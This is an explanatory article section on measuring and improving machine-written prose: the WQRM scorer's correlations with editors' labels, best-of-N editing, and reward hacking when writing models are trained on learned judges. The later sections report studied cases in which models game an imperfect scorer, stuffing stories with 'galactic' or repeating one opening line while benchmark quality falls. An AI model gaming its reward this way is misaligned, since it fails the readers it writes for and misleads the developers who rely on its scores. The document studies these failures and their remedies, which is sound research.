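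### WQRM's correlations and their missing minus signs

The researchers also scored the texts with WQRM, after splitting the news articles into paragraphs. They compared the scores with the overall label and with the number of faulty passages:

| Compared with WQRM's score | News articles | Search answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall slop label | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Number of faulty passages | 0.48 | 0.19 |

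The paper prints all four correlations as positive numbers, which doesn't fit its own interpretation. A higher WQRM score means better writing, so if quality falls as faults increase, the correlation between score and fault count must be negative. For example, three texts with 1, 4 and 7 faults and scores of 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5 have a correlation of −1.

The researchers conclude that writing quality decreases as the number of faults rises, so they probably reported only the size of each correlation, or reversed WQRM's scale before calculating it. If so, the figures in the table should be −0.25, −0.15, −0.48 and −0.19. Taken literally, the positive numbers would mean that WQRM scored sloppier texts higher and that a filter based on it would keep them, which seems unlikely given how well WQRM agreed with expert readers on edited drafts. A plot of scores against fault counts would have settled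 the question.

Assuming that the signs should be negative, a correlation of 0.25 with the label is still weak. The editors called 34% of the news articles slop. With that share, the average scores of slop and other articles differ by

0.25 / √(0.34 × 0.66) = 0.53 standard deviations

If the standard deviation is about 0.7 points, the gap is less than 0.4 points on WQRM's scale. In the trial with nine writers, gaps of half a point or less barely predicted which text a writer preferred.

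Suppose someone uses WQRM to discard the lowest-scoring quarter of 1,000 news articles, of which 340 are slop. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the filter will discard about 125 slop articles and 125 others. That is 37% of the slop, compared with 25% if articles were discarded at random. The share of slop among the remaining articles falls only from 34% to 29%. For the search answers, where the correlation was 0.15, the same filter would catch about a third of the slop. It could catch less, because with 123 judged answers the margin of error for the correlation would be about 0.18, so the true correlation could be zero.

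In news, WQRM's scores correlate much more strongly with the number of faults (0.48) than with the slop label (0.25), partly because a count contains more information than a yes-or-no label. An article with 12 faults and one with 5 may both be labeled slop, but WQRM can still score them differently. If fault counts followed a bell curve and the worst 34% of articles got the label, this loss of information would lower the correlation from 0.48 to about 0.37. The rest of the drop probably comes from the editors' different ideas of what counts as slop.

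### How unreliable labels limit any scorer

Disagreement among the editors limits any scorer, as it did with the general readers' choices between excerpts. To see how low the limit is for a correlation, think of each editor's label as a mixture of an opinion that editors share and a personal element that varies from editor to editor. A scorer that reads only the text could at best learn the shared opinion. Even if it did so perfectly, its correlation with the label of an editor picked at random could be no higher than

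highest possible correlation = √(correlation between two editors' labels)

When two editors use the label equally often, kappa is the same as the correlation between their labels. The editors' kappas therefore give a rough idea of the limit:

| Kappa between editors | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.07 (average of the three pairs, news) | 0.26 |
| 0.11 (best pair, all texts) | 0.33 |
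| 0.29 (best pair, news) | 0.54 |
| 0.60 (invented, for comparison) | 0.77 |

If 0.07 is the right figure for news, WQRM's 0.25 is almost as high as any scorer could get, but if 0.29 is right, WQRM reached less than half of the limit. The study had too few shared articles to show which figure is closer, so its weak correlations can't establish whether WQRM is good or bad at detecting slop. Across all the texts, the average kappa was zero, and if that were the true figure, there would be no shared opinion for a scorer to learn.

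In news, the correlation between marked faults and labels is 0.70, which is higher than any limit based on how much the editors actually agreed with each other. This is possible because the same editor marked the faults and assigned the label, so their taste affected both. The high correlation shows only that each editor was self-consistent, and a scorer might still fail to predict what another editor would call slop.

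Averaging the labels of several editors would raise the limit, because their personal differences partly cancel out. If the correlation between two editors is ρ, the reliability of the average of k editors' labels is

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.11, three editors would give a reliability of 0.27 and a limit of 0.52. Ten editors would give a reliability of 0.55 and a limit of 0.74. A fair test of WQRM as a slop detector would therefore need about ten editors to read every text, or a definition precise enough for two editors to agree on.

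## Using the score to improve machine-written prose

A writing-quality score can be used to improve machine prose in two ways, either to pick the best of several finished versions or as the reward when training a model to write. Picking is safer because it only chooses among texts the model already produces. Training changes what the model produces, and in two experiments from October 2026 it led to stories that scored higher and higher but did worse on a separate measure.

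### Finding and replacing faulty phrases

Chakrabarty and colleagues built an editing pipeline with three steps. A language model first lists the phrases in a draft that could be better. It then writes a replacement for each one. Finally, a program swaps the replacements in by find-and-replace, leaving the rest of the draft exactly as it was. Here is an invented draft:

> The kitchen was silent, a silence that spoke of years of unspoken grief. Martin washed the two cups and put one away.

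The first step might list "a silence that spoke of years of unspoken grief", and the second might suggest "except for the tap". After the swap, the first sentence reads "The kitchen was silent, except for the tap."

In their 2024 study, the researchers used prompts with a few examples to guide a model through these steps. For the new pipeline, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on LAMP's training pairs, with the phrases the editors had marked and their rewrites included as intermediate steps. This training uses the detailed annotations that WQRM's training leaves out.

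This method works well for faults within a single phrase, but much less well for paragraphs that are badly ordered or lack substance.

### Choosing the best of 20

A language model picks its words partly at random, so running the pipeline again on the same draft gives a different edit. Best-of-N selection takes advantage of this by keeping the highest-scoring edit, in this case out of 20. Here is an invented example with five edits:

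| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Draft | 4.1 |
| Edit 1 | 4.6 |
| Edit 2 | 3.8 |
| Edit 3 | 5.9 |
| Edit 4 | 5.0 |
| Edit 5 | 4.7 |

The edits average 4.8, so editing alone raises the score by 0.7 points. Choosing Edit 3 adds another 1.1 points and avoids Edit 2, which scored lower than the draft.

More candidates give a higher top score, but with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best one will on average be this far above the mean:

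| Number of edits | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 20 edits to 100 takes five times as much computing and adds only 0.64 standard deviations.

The top-scoring edit is also probably less of an improvement than its score suggests. Every score is part quality and part error, and the error has probably raised the highest score. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of one point, and quality and error each account for half of the variance. The best of 20 edits will then score about 1.87 points above the mean, but only half of that, about 0.93 points, will be real improvement. That is still worth having, and the nine professional writers in the WQRM trial preferred the top-scoring edits.

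### How machine and human authors scored

Chakrabarty and colleagues also used WQRM to compare language models with human authors in early 2025. For each of the 50 writing tasks in Style Mimic, they wrote a short prompt, averaging 30 words, and a detailed one, averaging 180.

| Prompt | Language models (median score) | Human writers (median score) |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 4.8 to 6.6 | 8.9 (award-winning authors) |
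| Detailed | About 7.0 for the newest models | 8.6 (MFA students) |

The newest models at the time were GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers conclude that language models write poorly when they must come up with the content themselves, and still fall well short of trained writers when a detailed prompt provides it. These prompts were often half to three-quarters as long as the paragraph they asked for, so they left the models much less to invent.

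These figures make the gap between machines and people look more certain than it is, because they come from the version of WQRM retrained on human paragraphs that were assigned high scores. The five award-winning authors who wrote some of those paragraphs also appear in Style Mimic, so WQRM had probably been trained on other work by some of the authors it scored. Better evidence comes from expert readers, who chose between writing by prompted models and by MFA writers without knowing which was which. Their choices support the direction of the gap but not its size.

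Comparisons between models avoid the problem with the human labels. GPT-4.5 had a reputation as the best model for writing, but WQRM scored it no higher than the other models.

### Is AI writing getting worse?

All of those models are now well out of date, and researchers mostly use LLM judges to assess newer ones. One common test, WritingBench, has 1,000 tasks in fields from law to advertising. A language model writes criteria for each task, and another scores the answers. *UniCreative* reports that GPT-4o scored 77.9 out of 100 on WritingBench's literature and art tasks, while o3, a later model that reasons before answering, scored 85.9.

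Some people who work with these models see a decline instead. Jared Friedman of the investment firm Y Combinator writes in its Winter 2027 list of startup ideas, *Requests for Startups*, that models have "actually gotten worse at writing" as they have improved at coding and mathematics. Friedman says they sound more robotic than models from 2024 and 2025 because the rewards that make them good at code flatten voice and style. Friedman also expects the major labs to put coding ahead of writing whenever they have to choose. The list gives no data and is meant to attract founders who want to build a better writing model.

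Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, repeats the claim and cites a measurement by a company called Parse, which gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that answers containing "I'd" had become much more common over time. This is evidence that the style has changed, but "I'd" isn't a fault in itself, since it can be used well in a sentence like "I'd cut the second paragraph."

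The WritingBench scores aren't strong evidence of improvement either. They measure how well an answer meets a list of criteria, which a robotic answer can do, and LLM judges have often preferred machine prose to published fiction. The scores are weak evidence against Friedman's explanation, though, since o3 came from the kind of training Friedman blames.

Expert readers could settle the argument by blindly comparing answers from 2024 and 2026 models to the same prompts. WQRM would be a poor substitute because it learned to recognize the faults of 2024 drafts, and a newer model could score well just by having different ones.

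### When a score becomes the target

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, means pursuing an imperfect score so hard that the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. It is caused by rare, large scoring errors, not by ordinary random error. With ordinary random error, as in the best-of-20 calculation, every extra point of score still brought half a point of quality.

Suppose the scorer overrates one edit in 500 by five points. A batch of 20 edits has about a 4% chance of including one of these, but a batch of 1,000 has an 86% chance. When a batch does include one, best-of-N selection will usually pick it.

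Training is riskier still, because whenever the model writes a text that the reward model overrates, training makes similar texts more likely. *POLARIS* (2026) points out that a trained reward model can also become less accurate as the writing model changes, because the new texts are less like the ones the reward model learned from.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model to write stories, using a scorer that had learned from the Reddit votes in *LitBench*. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 stories, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. They also tested the model on a separate creative-writing benchmark.

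Over 200 training steps, the scorer's ratings kept rising, but the benchmark score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost all of the model's stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model also mentioned the Reddit forum that the prompts came from more often in the reasoning it wrote before each story, up from 1% of cases to 59%.

This complicates Friedman's explanation, because the reward here had nothing to do with code. It came from readers' votes on stories, so a reward for good writing can also flatten style.

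### A judge and its reference move apart

Raychev and colleagues studied the same problem across models of many sizes. They first trained a judge with 32 billion parameters on the votes for 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and used it as the reference in place of human readers. They then had it label more pairs and used those labels to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

The team then used the smaller judges to train writing models. The writing model produced two stories for each prompt, the small judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely. Every ten steps, the team collected new stories, had both the small judge and the reference compare them, and turned the results into Elo ratings. As in chess, the difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often one side wins.

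In one run, the judge and the writing model each had 4 billion parameters, and the judge reasoned before giving its verdict:

| Training step | Rating by the judge used in training | Rating by the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 320 | 1808 | 803 |
| 460 | 1972 | 502 |

The two columns use separate scales, so only the change within each column means anything. A lead of d points predicts a win rate of

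1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The later model's rating was 164 points higher than the earlier model's under the small judge but 301 points lower under the reference. Its story would therefore win about 72% of comparisons under the small judge and about 15% under the reference.

With judges of this kind, larger writing models started to decline sooner. The 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320, while the two smaller models were still near their best at the end. A more capable model may find a judge's weaknesses faster, but this is tentative because each combination was run only once.

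Training with a larger judge improved the writer. Among judges that answered without reasoning, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the 4-billion-parameter writer's best rating from 1488 to 1719, enough to win about 79% of comparisons with the lower-rated version. A more accurate judge didn't always train a better writer. One judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better writer.

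These results all depend on the reference, which has its own weaknesses. The team found that 94% of the top-rated stories from one of the more successful runs had the same opening line. The reference compared two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect that thousands of them started alike.

### Penalties for new habits

The simplest remedy is to stop early and keep the version that does best on an independent measure. This would have given Baldo's story writer a benchmark score of 58.9 instead of 54.8.

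Baldo and colleagues wanted to keep training for longer, so they added penalties that change as the model does. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent texts with their scores and looks for a habit that the scorer seems to be rewarding. It can add one habit to a list each time. A smaller model then checks every new text against the list:

reward = score − 0.5 × (number of listed habits found)

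For example, a story that scores 12.2 but has three of the habits drops to 10.7, below a story that scores 11.0 and has none. With these penalties, the story writer's benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5.

The team also tried to repair a scorer on a second task, in which a model replies as a counselor. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. The new pairs contrasted good replies with replies that showed the unwanted habits. The retrained scorer's accuracy on its test set hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When the team trained the model with it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and the model picked up mostly different habits.

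### Three other ways to reward writing

*UniCreative* changes the reward itself. It uses a pairwise critic that first writes criteria suited to the request, such as atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The writing model produces six answers, and the critic compares each with another from the same group. The winner gets 2 points and the loser gets −2, with further penalties for unsuitable length or planning. The paper argues that comparisons are steadier than scores out of ten and less prone to reward hacking. The standard also rises as the model improves, because each answer is compared with another of the model's current answers. But the critic stays fixed, so the model can still learn to exploit its weaknesses.

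*Writing-Zero* (2025) offers some support for pairwise critics. Its critic did worse than a scalar reward model on some reward-model benchmarks, but a writing model trained with it scored 1.01 points higher on the team's own writing test. In a direct comparison between two other models, the one trained with the critic won 28 times, tied 120 and lost 18, which is too close to show a clear advantage.

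A second approach does without a judge. The writing model's reward is its own confidence, meaning the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word it wrote. This had worked for mathematics, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found that it pushes prose toward the obvious. Suppose that after "The sky was", a model gives "grey" a probability of 60%, "blue" 30% and "low" 10%. If it chooses words at those rates, its average reward is

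0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1 = −0.90

If it always writes "grey", the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. The best strategy is therefore to write the likeliest word every time.

The team's correction, TCER, compares the model after fine-tuning on good writing with the same model before it:

reward = ln p + k(1 − p)^λ ln(p / q)

Here p is a word's probability after fine-tuning, q is its probability before, and k and λ set the strength of the correction. Suppose fine-tuning raised "low" from 2% to 10% and left "grey" at 60%. With k and λ both set to 1, the correction raises the reward for "low" from −2.30 to −0.85 and leaves "grey" at −0.51. "Grey", the more obvious word, still has the higher reward, but by a much smaller margin.

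The third approach rewards a model for doing what the user asked. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026) call their version WRL in *From Coarse to Fine*.

One way to train a reward model without labeling anything by hand is to start with a request that has several requirements, such as a 300-word letter to a landlord that mentions the boiler and ends with a question. A language model answers the full request, then answers versions with some of the requirements removed. The reward model learns to score the answer to the full request highest.

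All three teams report results for the literature and art tasks in WritingBench:

| Reward | Writing model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UniCreative*'s pairwise critic | Qwen3 8B | 73.7 | 80.8 |
| TCER | Qwen2.5 7B, already fine-tuned | 63.1 | 67.8 |
| WRL | Qwen2.5 7B | 53.0 | 59.0 |

Uncorrected confidence raised the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model only to 64.6, so the correction accounts for most of TCER's gain. Across all of WritingBench, WRL raised Qwen2.5 7B from 57.0 to 64.4, but Llama 3.1 8B only from 47.0 to 48.5. WritingBench also somewhat favors WRL, because it tests whether answers meet requirements for style, format and length, which is close to what WRL rewards.

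Language models gave all of these scores, so a method that makes prose more appealing to LLM judges would look as successful in this table as one that makes it better for readers.

### Will better scorers reduce slop?

There is decent evidence that better scorers can reduce clumsy prose. Professional writers preferred the edits that WQRM ranked highest, and writing models trained with larger judge models did better by the reference's standard. Scorers have plenty of room to improve. The critic in *Rewarding Creativity* was trained partly on more than 4,000 pairs of stories judged by screenwriters, but it agreed with human judges only 68% of the time.

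But a more accurate scorer won't necessarily stay reliable when it's used for training. Accuracy on a fixed test didn't reliably predict which judge would train the better writer, and fixing a scorer's known weaknesses led the counseling model to exploit new ones. Regular checks during training seem more promising than searching for a scorer without faults.

A better scorer also does nothing about slop defined by volume, effort or unwanted messages, and it could make those problems worse. Someone who sends an unsolicited essay to a hundred magazines could use best-of-20 selection to improve every copy, and the editors would have to read further before rejecting it.

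### Will a shared scorer make prose more uniform?

Training on a single scorer can make one model's writing more uniform, as the repeated opening line and the "galactic" stories show. This happens because a scorer that rates one text at a time rates the thousandth copy of a good opening as highly as the first.

It is harder to say whether a shared scorer would make different models write alike. The best evidence comes from Baldo's counseling experiments, which used the same scorer to train one model on single replies and another on whole conversations. Both models developed some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. Retraining the scorer led to mostly different habits. This suggests that the habits depend heavily on the scorer, so companies that shared one might well end up with similar prose. But the two models that shared a scorer also started from the same Qwen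 model, which could explain part of the similarity.

Using WQRM to choose among edits could also make machine prose more varied at first, if the replacements differ. Language models from different companies already share many stock phrases, and WQRM learned from editors who cut them. Best-of-20 selection also leaves the writing model unchanged, so one habit is less likely to take over. Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't report whether the best edits resembled one another more than the drafts did.

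That would be easy to check by taking 1,000 texts from before and after selection or training and counting how many share an opening line, a distinctive word or a type of ending. Running the same count on several companies' models would show whether they were converging. A scorer's average rating can't show this, because it would be just as high for one good story repeated 1,000 times as for 1,000 different good stories.
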